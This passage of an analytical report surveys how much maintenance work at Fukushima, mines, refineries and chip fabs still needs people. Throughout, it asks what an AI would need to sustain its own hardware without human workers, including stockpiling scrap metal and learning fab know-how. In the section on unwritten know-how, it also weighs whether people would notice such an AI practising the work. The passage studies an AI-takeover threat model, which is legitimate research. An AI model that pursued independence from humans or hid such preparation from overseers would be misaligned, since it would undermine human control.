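| Making and installing large transformers | Workers do much of it by hand. | 0 to 1 |

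### Fukushima Daiichi

In most of these examples, a person can walk over and free a robot that gets stuck. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, radiation keeps people out of the places that most need work. Three reactors melted down there after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, leaving about 880 metric tons of fuel debris, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026).

TEPCO, which owns the Fukushima plant, has so far removed less than a gram of fuel debris. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reported that the first attempt began in August 2024, more than 13 years after the accident, and stopped twice before resuming in late October. In November, TEPCO brought out a piece weighing 0.693 grams. A second attempt in April 2025 lasted nine days. CNIC's *News Watch* describes a device like a fishing rod, which lowered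 a claw on a wire and picked up small fragments. They weighed 0.187 grams, according to Japan's industry ministry, METI (2025). Together, the two attempts removed one billionth of the debris.

TEPCO is now using a much more capable machine, a 22-meter, 4.6-ton robot arm. The Japanese institute IRID led its development, which began in 2017 (IRID, 2026). Problems continued after the arm was ready to leave the test center in 2026. Engineers had to seal a connector after water in it interrupted communications. Then, during checks at the plant in July, a brake in one joint wouldn't release. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing.

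The arm finally went into the reactor's containment vessel on October 2. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm will cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and map the inside in 3D over about half a year. TEPCO expects to collect more debris in 2027, probably several grams.

Part of the delay comes from having to plan for every breakdown. The arm passes through an opening with one or two centimeters to spare. Operators run movement programs they have tested on a full-size copy of the opening, and they monitor the motor current so they can pull the arm back before a joint fails. They have also practiced removing the arm without any working cameras. If the tip gets stuck, they will cut it off and abandon the investigation.

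A second robot, a two-armed machine in the sealed box behind the opening, maintains the arm by changing its tools and replacing cameras that radiation has damaged. This is an example of robots repairing robots, although people control the second robot remotely, which puts it at level 2. It can do only a few kinds of repair. If it breaks down too, TEPCO expects replacing it to take a long time.

Work goes much faster when the objects are intact and the equipment fits them. In the same reactor building, operators use a remote-controlled crane to lift fuel assemblies about four meters long out of a storage pool and into a protective container (Nuclear Engineering International). TEPCO removed 28 unused assemblies in July and seven of 587 used ones by mid-August (The Japan Times, *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor*, 2026). It hopes to finish by March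 2029 and has already emptied the pools at two other reactors.

Robots at an ordinary power plant would have an easier job than the arm at Fukushima because they would have accurate drawings, more room and undamaged equipment, and most areas would have little radiation. But a fire, flood or explosion could leave a plant in a state nobody had planned for. *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that wreckage still covers the upper floors of Fukushima's first reactor after 15 years. At the third reactor, the only usable opening is about 14 centimeters wide, so TEPCO had to explore with tiny drones (*Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones*, TEPCO, 2026). Large-scale debris removal there will start in the 2037 fiscal year at the earliest.

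The Japanese government and TEPCO hope that AI can speed this up. 김 (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the government and TEPCO plan to form a group of companies and universities by the end of 2026 to work on robots that AI controls directly. Possible projects include drones that survey the buildings and arms that cut up and remove pipes. Better AI could shorten the months that operators spend planning and rehearsing each movement, but it wouldn't stop radiation from destroying cameras or widen the openings.

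## Mining and refining the raw materials

Power plants, data centers and robots all need spare parts made from metals and minerals that somebody has to mine and purify. Copper carries electricity in nearly every machine. Iron becomes the steel in transformers, pumps and buildings. Rare earths go into the magnets in robot motors, lithium into batteries, and gallium into power electronics and the lasers in some optical links. Manufacturers melt the silicon for chips in pots made of high-purity quartz.

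Western Australia supplied 41.6% of the world's lithium and 35.6% of its iron ore in 2024, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2024–25* (2026). The state has some of the world's most automated mines, so it is a good place to see how much work automation still leaves for people.

### From copper ore to wire

Most copper ore is less than 1% copper. If the ore contains 0.6% and the mine recovers 90% of that, each ton of copper takes about 185 tons of ore (1 ÷ (0.006 × 0.9)), plus the waste rock around it. In an open-pit mine, the copper goes through these stages:

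1. Rigs drill holes in the rock. Workers load the holes with explosives and set them off.
2. Excavators load the broken rock into trucks, which take it to a crusher. People drive most of the excavators and clear boulders that jam the crusher.
3. Conveyors carry the ore to rotating drums called mills, where steel balls grind it to powder. Workers replace conveyor rollers, torn belts and the mills' steel linings.
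4. The powder goes into tanks of water, chemicals and air bubbles. Copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float, which produces a concentrate that is about a quarter copper. Workers unblock pipes and rebuild pumps that the grit has worn out.
5. A smelter melts the concentrate and removes most of the iron and sulfur. Workers open and close the furnace outlets, break off hardened crust and rebuild the brick lining.
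6. A refinery passes an electric current through plates of impure copper, and nearly pure copper builds up on other plates. Workers fix short circuits and clean sludge out of the tanks.
7. A wire mill melts the pure copper, casts it into rod and pulls the rod through smaller and smaller holes. Workers thread the machines and rejoin wire that breaks.

### Driverless trucks, drills and trains

Robots have taken over more of the hauling than of any other stage. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. China had 3,843 of them, up from 562 two years earlier, according to Mining Technology. The total includes trucks that are equipped for autonomy but may still have drivers. Autonomous drills are less common. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global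 Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 426 at surface mines in June.

Most mines still use drivers. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* put the autonomous share of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders at 4.2% worldwide. The large Australian iron ore companies are far ahead. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara drive themselves, according to Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. The company's driverless trains, each 2.4 kilometers long, carry ore from 16 mines to two ports (the National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*). At Roy Hill, another Pilbara mine, 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million metric tons of material (The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026)).

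Evans attributes the success of driverless hauling to repeatable routes in controlled environments. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes such an environment at Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine, where the trucks follow set courses inside a gated zone. Any other vehicle must carry precise GPS equipment, and a controller checks that it appears on the system before letting it in. The trucks then slow down or stop to keep clear of it. Lasers and radar detect other obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck in front. One controller in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, monitors roughly 25 trucks.

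It also helps that a truck can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. But somebody still has to move the rock or repair the road that stopped it. The BBC's reporter watched a couple of trucks stop on rough ground.

Driverless trucks get more done mainly because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto's manager in the Pilbara estimated the productivity gain at about 15%. The trade magazine Skillings cites an older company estimate of 700 extra operating hours per truck each year. Skillings also reports that a study at the Yimin mine in China found a 35% increase in the maximum number of daily haul shifts per truck, though the average gain could be smaller.

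Mining companies also say the trucks have made their sites much safer, which is plausible because fewer people work near heavy machinery. But trucks have lost their grip on wet roads, and a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down one while workers were repairing its front end. The workers got out of the way in time. A mine with no people wouldn't need safeguards for them, but the broken-down train would still need repairs.

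### What people still do by hand

The tires on the largest haul trucks are about four meters tall and weigh several tons. To change one, technicians jack up the truck, undo the nuts and pull the wheel off with a machine that grips it. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* describes a truck that slipped off its jacks as fitters removed the last of its left rear tires, crushing one of the jacks. Nobody was under the truck, so nobody was hurt. Modern Mining (2025) describes equipment that makes the job safer but doesn't replace the technicians. Remote-controlled clamps hold the wheel while a technician stands at a distance, and a rig supports a 36-kilogram tool for tightening nuts.

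Conveyors have thousands of rollers, and a seized one can damage the belt. By 2014, an Australian company had developed Spidler, a robot that travels along a conveyor, lifts the belt and changes the rollers. Engineering News' *Spidler®* reported that an unplanned roller change stopped production for an average of 69 minutes. BHP (2026) announced plans with a belt manufacturer to explore inspection robots, automatic belt alignment and X-ray scanning, building on work at its Escondida copper mine. These systems would find or prevent faults, but people would still have to replace torn belts.

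Robots have made more progress with relining grinding mills, which means replacing the heavy steel plates inside the drum. In *Mill relining automation*, the engineers Gwynn-Jones, Groves and colleagues estimate that mills lose 2% to 5% of the year to this job, or about 7 to 18 days. An hour of lost production at one of the largest mills can cost $80,000 to $200,000. Traditionally, a crew works inside the drum, where the plates can fall on them. The engineers' employer, Russell Mineral Equipment, has built machines that remove and fit the plates with fewer people inside, and mines have used its automated equipment in more than 30 relines.

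A mill typically needs relining only two or three times a year, so engineers can rarely test improvements. Some mines also have to use up their old plates before switching to ones that suit the machines. The mining company Freeport said in 2023 that it had "largely removed" crews from inside a mill in Indonesia, but InvestMETS's *Freeport says RME ‘engineering the risk’ out of vital maintenance task* reports that people still went in for jobs such as washing it down. If people were unavailable and robots couldn't finish the relining alone, the mill would probably have to stop within about half a year.

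Underground mines are harder to automate because tunnels are cramped, satellite navigation doesn't work, and the layout changes with every blast. Miners traditionally stand at the rock face and push explosives and detonators into blast holes by hand. *Mechanised, wireless development charging* (Taylor and Adam, 2023) describes Avatel, a machine that lets one person do this from an enclosed cab. Its detonators are wireless, so nobody has to connect wires at the face. Avatel has set up live blasts at the Kittilä mine in Finland (Engineer Live, *Experts partner to fire semi-automated, wireless development blast at Kittilä mine*). But in August 2026, BHP was still advertising for people to prepare and charge blast holes at its Olympic Dam copper mine (*Miner Stope Blasting*, 2026).

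After a blast, crews knock down loose rock, bolt steel mesh to the roof and walls, and often spray on concrete. Machines do much of the drilling and spraying, usually with an operator nearby. Ore can get stuck on its way down, and workers sometimes free it with more explosives. The regulator NSW Resources describes this practice in *Unintentional detonation of explosive device* (2025), about an Australian mine where an explosive went off by accident. A robot could place the charge, but it would first have to identify which rock was holding up the rest.

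In smelters, molten material hardens wherever it cools and can block outlets, channels and gas ducts. Workers clear it with drills, jackhammers and jets of oxygen. Robot arms can open a furnace outlet or take a sample because the position hardly changes, but blockages are harder for them to clear because each one has a different shape. If a delay lets the furnace cool too far, its contents can solidify, and workers may have to dig them out before it can run again.

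The table gives approximate automation levels, on the same scale as for data centers and power plants.

| Task | Most advanced example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hauling and drilling in open pits | Machines work by themselves while controllers monitor them. | 3 |
| Moving ore by rail | Rio Tinto runs driverless trains. | 3 |
| Relining mills | Machines handle the plates, with crews supervising and cleaning. | 1 to 2 |
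| Charging explosives underground | One person operates Avatel from a cab. | 1 |
| Changing truck tires | Technicians use powered clamps and lifting rigs. | 1 |
| Repairing trucks and conveyors | Technicians do most of the work. | 0 to 1 |
| Clearing stuck ore and furnace crust | Workers use explosives, hand tools and machines. | 0 to 1 |

### Who works at a driverless mine?

Rio Tinto's *Gudai-Darri* describes the company's most advanced iron ore mine, which has 26 driverless trucks, five autonomous drills, self-driving water carts and a robotic laboratory for testing ore. When it opened in 2022, Rio Tinto said the mine would need around 600 permanent workers.

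That number is less surprising given how few drivers the trucks replaced. A truck running nonstop would operate 8,760 hours a year and need about 4.4 drivers working 2,000 hours each, or about 114 drivers for all 26 trucks. With ordinary trucks, the mine would have had at most about 714 workers instead of 600, so automating every truck reduced the workforce by at most about 16%.

Automating vehicles makes maintenance a larger share of the remaining work. If 200 of those 714 workers were mechanics and electricians, their share would rise from 28% to 33% once the drivers left, even if the mine hired no more of them. There is less evidence that the total amount of maintenance increases. Trucks that run longer each year need more frequent servicing, but the mine needs fewer of them to move the same ore, and GlobalData lists longer machine and tire life among the benefits of autonomy. The sensors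 and radio networks add some maintenance work.

The BBC reports that Rio Tinto's former drivers mostly became controllers, moved to other machines such as excavators, or went to drive trucks at other sites. None of these is a maintenance job, although metal fitters and electricians are both among the ten largest occupations in Australian mining, according to Jobs and Skills Australia.

Automation hasn't reduced mining employment in Western Australia so far. The state had 135,693 full-time-equivalent jobs at mine sites in 2024, after eight years of growth (Government of Western Australia, *WA resources sector powers ahead with record jobs growth*). Iron ore accounted for 65,359 of them, up by 4,500 in a year (Resources Review, *Mining jobs soar in WA amid talent gaps*). These figures show how much work a mine involves besides driving trucks. They aren't evidence that driverless trucks create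 jobs, because new mines and high metal prices probably explain much of the growth.

Some of that work exists only to support the people on site. About 400 workers are at Greater Nammuldi at any one time, and all of them have to fly in, eat and sleep. An AI without human workers could close the camp and the airport, but it would still need the workshop.

### Spruce Pine and other small suppliers

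Large mining companies can afford control rooms and specially designed robots, but many smaller suppliers can't, and some of them are hard to replace. The best-known example is Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine unusually pure quartz. Common estimates of the town's share of the quartz used in pots for melting silicon range from 70% to 90%.

Much of the work is ordinary quarrying, but purification is more specialized. The companies crush the rock, float off other minerals and use strong chemicals to remove most of the remaining impurities. They keep the details secret, so a robot that could drive the excavators and fix the pumps might still be unable to make a usable product. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, both companies stopped work. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later, and stocks further down the supply chain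 helped prevent a chip shortage.

Only hundreds of people work at these sites, so an AI wouldn't need many robots to replace them. Replacing the workers at the many other small suppliers would be harder. A copper mine needs explosives, tires, conveyor belts, flotation chemicals and steel grinding balls, all from different factories. Suppose a supply chain had 1,000 sites with no substitute, and robots had a 99.9% chance of being able to run each one, independently of the others. The chance that they could run them all would be 37% (0.999 to the 1,000th power).

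Many suppliers have substitutes. Manufacturers can purify quartz from other deposits or make very pure silica chemically, though at a higher cost. Gallium is harder to produce independently of other industries, because nearly all of it is a by-product of refining aluminum ore, mostly in China. An AI would need part of an aluminum industry to produce a few tons of new gallium.

### Scrap and stockpiles

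An AI could avoid much of this mining by using metal that people have already produced. Roughly 400 million metric tons of copper are in use in wires, pipes and machines, and mines produce about 23 million tons each year. If an AI needed 1% as much copper as today's mines supply, the metal in use would last it more than 1,700 years, even without recycling.

Recycling would stretch the supply further. If robots recovered a share r of the copper whenever a part wore out, each ton would eventually make this many tons of parts:

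total parts = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

That is two tons if robots recover half the copper each time, and ten tons if they recover 90%.

Collecting scrap is also easier for robots than making repairs, because they don't have to put anything back together and can cut or crush whatever they can't unscrew. For copper, scrap would replace the first four stages of production, from blasting to flotation. An AI would still need a furnace, a refinery and a wire mill, along with robots to maintain them.

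Other materials are harder to recycle. Copper left in scrap steel can make the steel crack during processing, so robots would have to sort the metals well. They could reuse some rare-earth magnets whole and recover lithium from old batteries. But each device contains very little gallium, and quartz pots crack and pick up impurities in use. A stockpile is the better solution for quartz, since the purified sand keeps indefinitely and several years' supply would fit in a few warehouses.

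Scrap could therefore last a very long time if an AI only replaced worn-out hardware, but it wouldn't support rapid growth for long. If the AI's infrastructure contained 4 million tons of copper and kept doubling in size, after seven doublings it would need more than all the copper now in use.

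## Keeping chip factories running

Robots could recover the copper from a worn-out GPU, but they couldn't turn the GPU back into a working chip. An AI that had to replace its own hardware would need chip factories, called fabs. Fabs are among the most automated factories in the world, and some production areas have hardly anyone in them, yet a large fab still employs thousands of people.

### Wafers on ceiling rails

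A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. Machines coat a wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film and measure the result. They repeat this with different materials and patterns. A wafer of advanced chips goes through more than 1,000 steps over about three months.

People rarely touch the wafers, which travel in sealed boxes of up to 25. Small vehicles carry the boxes along ceiling rails and lower them to the machines, and a robot arm inside each machine unloads the box. Software called a manufacturing execution system tracks every box, chooses its next machine and loads the right settings. Fab owners had a strong reason to automate this part, because people shed skin and fibers, and a single speck can ruin a chip.

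SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics* summarizes a talk by Russell Dover of Lam Research, an American maker of fab machines. Fabs have needed nobody at the front of the machines since ceiling vehicles arrived in the early 2000s, but there has been almost no automation at the back, where technicians do the maintenance.

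The machines need so much attention because small errors add up. For 90% of chips to survive 1,000 steps, each step can ruin only about one chip in 10,000. A machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment may also spoil weeks of production before anyone notices.

### What the people do

Much of the work is preventive maintenance. Technicians stop a machine on a schedule, clean it and replace the parts that wear. They then realign it and run test wafers to confirm that it works as before, a step called requalification. Procedures differ between equipment makers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*, chip companies still depend heavily on workers' experience for this work and record much of it by hand.

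Other engineers look for the causes of defects. If chips near the edges of wafers start to fail, the cause could be a worn part in one of dozens of machines, a bad batch of chemicals, or a setting that somebody changed weeks ago. The engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers, look at the defects under a microscope, and run tests on the machines they suspect. An AI could do most of this without a robot, until somebody has to open a machine.

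The "subfab," the level below the production floor, contains vacuum pumps, coolers and equipment that burns or washes toxic exhaust. The exhaust leaves powder that clogs pumps and pipes, so technicians have to clean or replace them. Workers also connect gas cylinders, and some of the gases ignite on contact with air or can kill in tiny amounts. They hook up acid supplies and change the filters in the plant that purifies the fab's water. A large fab can use tens of millions of liters a day.

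### Cleaning one chamber

An etching machine removes material from a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. Some of that material sticks to the chamber's walls. As it builds up, it changes the plasma and drops flakes on the wafers, so technicians have to open the chamber every few weeks or months. The details vary by machine, but the job usually goes roughly like this:

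1. Software takes the chamber out of production after a set number of wafers or plasma hours. The machine burns off some of the deposits with plasma, flushes out toxic gases with nitrogen and cools down (one to three hours).
2. Technicians lock off the power and gas, bring the chamber up to normal air pressure, check for toxic gas and lift the lid (up to an hour).
3. They remove the worn parts, such as the ring that surrounds the wafer. The plasma eats into this ring, and a loss of less than a millimeter can spoil the chips at the wafer's edge (one to two hours).
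4. They wipe the walls with lint-free cloths, pure water and alcohol, without scratching the coating (one to three hours).
5. They fit clean parts and new seals, center the ring to within about a tenth of a millimeter, and tighten the bolts evenly to a set torque (one to two hours).
6. They close the lid, pump out the air and check for leaks (two to four hours).
7. The machine processes dummy wafers to give the walls a stable coating, then test wafers. If the etching speed is within about 1% or 2% of its target and the wafers have picked up almost no new particles, an engineer returns the chamber to production (three to six hours).

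The whole job therefore takes about 10 to 20 hours, though much of that is waiting. The tolerances are very tight. A typical leak test allows the pressure to rise by about one millitorr a minute with the pumps off. At that rate, the chamber would take about a year and a half to fill with air.

If the chamber fails a test, technicians may have to open it again and look for a pinched seal, a fingerprint or a part that sits slightly crooked. Bolts often cause trouble. Cleanroom Technology's *Lam Research unveils fab maintenance robot for semiconductor production* reports that people make errors up to 5% of the time when they tighten the bolts that seal a chamber. These errors can make the chamber's temperature uneven, which reduces the number of good chips or takes the machine out of production.

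A chip factory without technicians would stop fairly soon, even if nothing broke. Every wafer passes through many kinds of machine, so production would end once all the machines of any one essential kind were too dirty to use. Software could delay this by running the line slowly and accepting more bad chips, but probably for months at most.

### Looking after an extreme-ultraviolet machine

The most advanced chips also depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. These machines print patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs roughly $200 million, or nearly twice that for the newest type.

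The hardest part to maintain is the light source. Every second, a generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, through a vacuum. A laser hits every droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light, and more mirrors direct it to the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it.

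Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections (0.7 to the 11th power). If every mirror's reflectivity fell by one percentage point, to 69%, the wafer would get about 15% less light, and the machine would have to print more slowly.

The collector takes the most damage because it is close to the exploding tin. Hydrogen gas removes much of the tin that lands on it, but technicians eventually have to replace it with a clean one. They also replace droplet generators, whose narrow nozzles can clog, and maintain the laser, pumps and cooling system. After a big job, they have to realign the light path and print test patterns. Successive layers of a chip must line up to within a few nanometers, though the machine's own sensors and motors make the finest adjustments.

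ASML stations its own engineers at customers' fabs to do much of this work. They cover every shift and can call on specialists elsewhere when a fault is unfamiliar. ASML's newer designs also make the job easier by letting technicians refill the tin while the machine runs and reach the collector through its own door.

Changes like these would also help robots. A collector has a known shape and position, so a purpose-built lifting machine could probably swap it. But Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers, both in Germany, so an AI would need their factories as well as the fab.

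### Staff and service crews

GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, employs about 2,500 people at its fab in Malta, New York. TSMC expected its first three fabs in Arizona to need about 6,000, or 2,000 each. These numbers include engineers, managers and office staff as well as technicians. Because people work in shifts, far fewer are on site at any moment.

The equipment makers have their own crews in addition to these workers. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* reports that Lam had about 19,700 full-time employees at the end of 2025. That was about 300 more than three months earlier, mostly because of hiring for field support and research. ASML had about 44,000 employees in 2024. Both totals include many people who design and build machines, as well as service engineers.

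Lam's customers have more than 100,000 of its chambers. If technicians cleaned each one six times a year and spent 16 working hours on each cleaning, the work would take roughly 9.6 million hours a year. That is about 4,800 full-time workers, some employed by Lam and some by the fabs. Cleaning these chambers is only part of a fab's upkeep, but it is repetitive enough to be a good first job for robots.

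### Robots behind the machines

Lam sells a robot for this job called Dextro. It is a mobile unit with a robotic arm, and a fab technician or engineer operates it. According to Cleanroom Technology, Dextro's tasks include tightening the bolts that seal the chamber and cleaning polymer off the chamber's side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who do that cleaning by hand have to wear heavy breathing equipment. Notebookcheck's *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance* reports that Dextro is twice as precise as manual work.

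Dextro at first worked only on two series of Lam's etching machines, but by the end of 2025 it covered six types of Lam machine. On an earnings call in July 2026, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said that the number of maintenance tasks Dextro could automate had doubled since January. According to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Archer also said that customers were adopting Dextro rapidly and that their machines more often worked correctly the first time after maintenance. But he said the rollout was still in its "very early stages."

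Lam has an interest in praising its own robot, and Archer gave no success rate or number of interventions. Still, Dextro is probably the best evidence that robots can do skilled maintenance inside a fab. Lam has a big advantage in designing both the robot and the chamber, because its engineers know the position of every bolt. A robot that could also service other companies' machines would be harder for Lam to build.

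Other robots inspect the subfab. At GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have walked about 900 kilometers and made over 90,000 inspections since April, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). That is about 200 inspections a day for each robot. The robots completed 99% of their missions, though the article does not say how often people had to rescue them. GlobalFoundries employees, who still do the repairs, said in an interview published by Boston Dynamics that the data would help them plan maintenance.

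GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, in early 2027, initially to find out which tasks it could do. Industry Tap's *Humanoid Robots Step Into Chip Factories for the First Time in Europe* (2025) reported that STMicroelectronics was working with the Italian company Oversonic Robotics to bring humanoids into its factories, although The Korea Daily later called GlobalFoundries the first chip maker to pursue tests of a humanoid. Neither project has produced results comparable with Dextro's or Spot's.

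The table gives approximate automation levels, on the same scale as for data centers, power plants and mines.

| Task | Most advanced example | Who supervises | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying wafers | Ceiling vehicles follow a schedule set by software. | Control-room staff | 3 |
| Inspecting the subfab | Spot patrols and collects readings. | Maintenance staff | 2 to 3 |
| Tightening bolts and cleaning chamber walls | Dextro does both on some Lam machines. | A technician or engineer at the machine | 2 |
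| Finding the causes of defects | AI helps engineers analyze data. | Engineers | 1 to 2 |
| Servicing EUV machines | Engineers use lifting equipment. | ASML and fab staff | 0 to 1 |
| Replacing pumps, gas cylinders and filters | Technicians do most of the work. | Fab staff and contractors | 0 to 1 |
| Repairing unexpected faults | Technicians do the work, with help from software. | Fab staff and equipment makers | 0 to 1 |

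### Plans for fabs without people

Samsung has the most detailed public timetable for putting robots into chip factories. 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reports that Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team to reduce the manual work left in its fabs, such as maintaining equipment, supplying parts and looking after the buildings. Samsung plans to choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. The robots will probably do preventive maintenance first, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

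Asia Business Daily's *Robot Shares Rise on News of Samsung Semiconductor's 100% Robot Production* reported in 2024 that Samsung was testing a two-armed robot from Rainbow Robotics and expected to introduce unmanned production in new fabs before old ones. In March 2026, Samsung presented a plan for humanoids to inspect equipment (Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids*, 2026). In January 2027, it will also show its own humanoid for precision manufacturing, and it wants to have AI-run factories by 2030 (Kim, *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, 2026).

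Its Korean rival SK hynix also aims to have an "autonomous fab" by 2030. TrendForce cites a report that SK hynix will install 2,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Cheongju site to run AI agents and digital twins (detailed simulations of the factory). Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron are also reportedly working on common charging standards for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). This rare cooperation between rivals suggests they expect to use a lot of robots.

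The wider industry expects slower change. In the summer of 2025, Korean industry groups surveyed 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. About half thought that automating preventive maintenance would take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, or late 2033. Samsung's timetable is consistent with this, because its robots are only due to start work in 2028. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes maintenance automation so far as "confined to isolated pilot projects."

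In *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, Shim attributes the delay more to a lack of standards than of technology. SEMI is the trade association for chip equipment makers and their suppliers. According to its white paper, more than 97% of the logistics for machine parts isn't designed for robots, so people have to unpack the parts and carry them to the machines. The paper recommends modular machines, standard packaging and common interfaces for robots.

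SEMI writes standards, so it may overstate how much they would help. Companies could also avoid some of the problem by using general-purpose robots that can open ordinary packages and reach into ordinary machines. Language models have become much better at controlling robots since the survey, so automation may come sooner than its respondents expected. But a robot that fits a seal correctly nine times out of ten would do more harm than good in a fab, since a bad seal can lose the fab a day of production.

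### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even very dexterous robots would need to know what to do. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how hard it would be for an AI to learn this. Lee guessed that restarting the fabs without their staff might take decades. Lee also suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks. If so, the remaining staff are there mainly to fix machines, the work that depends most on unwritten knowledge.

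AI Impacts makes a similar argument, calling much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain "local and illegible." Other organizations have had trouble copying this knowledge. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't solve this problem, since most people couldn't do the work without training. AI Impacts concludes that an AI would have to test its skills on the real supply chain before it could safely do without people, and that people would probably notice the tests.

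People might notice an AI practicing without being alarmed, though. Samsung and SK hynix want AI and robots to run their fabs, so an AI could get much of its practice during its normal work.

This supports Cotra's first reply, that companies will train AI on the work because automating it is profitable. Lee was unsure how profitable it would be, since replacing the staff would save their salaries but might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Collier, the moderator, added that the United States lacks people with the right training. The plans chip makers have announced since then suggest that Cotra was right about the incentive.

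The training data may not exist, which would be a harder problem. If workers write their maintenance records by hand and every equipment maker uses different formats, an AI can't easily learn from those records. Some of what technicians know, such as how a seal feels when it seats properly, may not be in the records. Robots like Dextro could help by recording the position and force of every movement, but only for the tasks they already do.

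Cotra's second reply, that a capable enough AI could learn by trial and error, applies even to tasks that no company had bothered to automate. But the experiments would take time and use up wafers and spare parts.

### How know-how has moved

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a partial test of Lee's argument. TSMC began building it in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025 because too few skilled workers were available to install the equipment. TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more.

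The fab started volume production in late 2024. That October, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said that the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan. So a new workforce can learn to run an advanced fab within a few years. But this workforce had expert teachers, and there would be no such teachers in Lee's scenario.

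Intel's experience shows why teachers matter. For decades, Intel copied its working fabs in fine detail when it built new ones, a policy it called "Copy Exactly," because its engineers couldn't always tell which differences would affect the chips. An AI that inherited an intact fab would have the machines and their last good settings, so it could avoid much of this problem. It would still have to restore those settings every time it replaced a part.

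A case closer to a sudden loss of experts came in October 2022, when new American export rules led Lam and other equipment makers to pull their staff out of the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC. YMTC kept making chips and later sold more advanced ones, but it still had its own engineers and may have found other help. This suggests that a fab can cope for a while without its suppliers' service crews, but it is little evidence of how a fab would do if it lost everyone.

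### What AI has learned so far

In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, an SK hynix vice president says that AI software based on engineers' judgments and expertise has cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%. This is good evidence that companies can put some of their engineers' tacit knowledge into software. However, the software advises engineers, and the time saved doesn't show how many problems it could solve alone.

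Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam ran a contest between engineers and algorithms, published in *Nature* in 2023, to test whether algorithms could replace experience. The goal was to develop an etching process in a simulation while spending as little as possible on experiments. Algorithms that started from scratch beat the best engineer in fewer than 5% of attempts. The cheapest method, in which the engineer did the early work and an algorithm finished it, cost about half as much as the engineer working alone.

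The contest supports Lee's view that experience matters, especially at the start, when there is little data. But those algorithms used no knowledge of physics or chemistry. Today's language models can draw on textbooks and papers to choose their first experiments, so they would probably do much better.

A wafer takes about three months to finish, so an AI that relied on finished chips would get only about four rounds of feedback a year. It could learn faster by measuring wafers partway through and running many experiments at once. Simulation would also help. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes how a simulated memory chip and machine learning can find the causes of failures with fewer test wafers. SK hynix wants its digital twins to reduce trial and error on real production lines (Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous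 fab by 2030*).

Lee's estimate of "decades" therefore seems too long for an AI that had intact machines, good records and robots able to do the work. A few years is more plausible, going by how long TSMC took in Arizona, but every mistake could ruin parts that the AI might not yet be able to make. It would lose far fewer parts if it learned while people still worked in the fabs and could correct it.

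## Building enough robots without people

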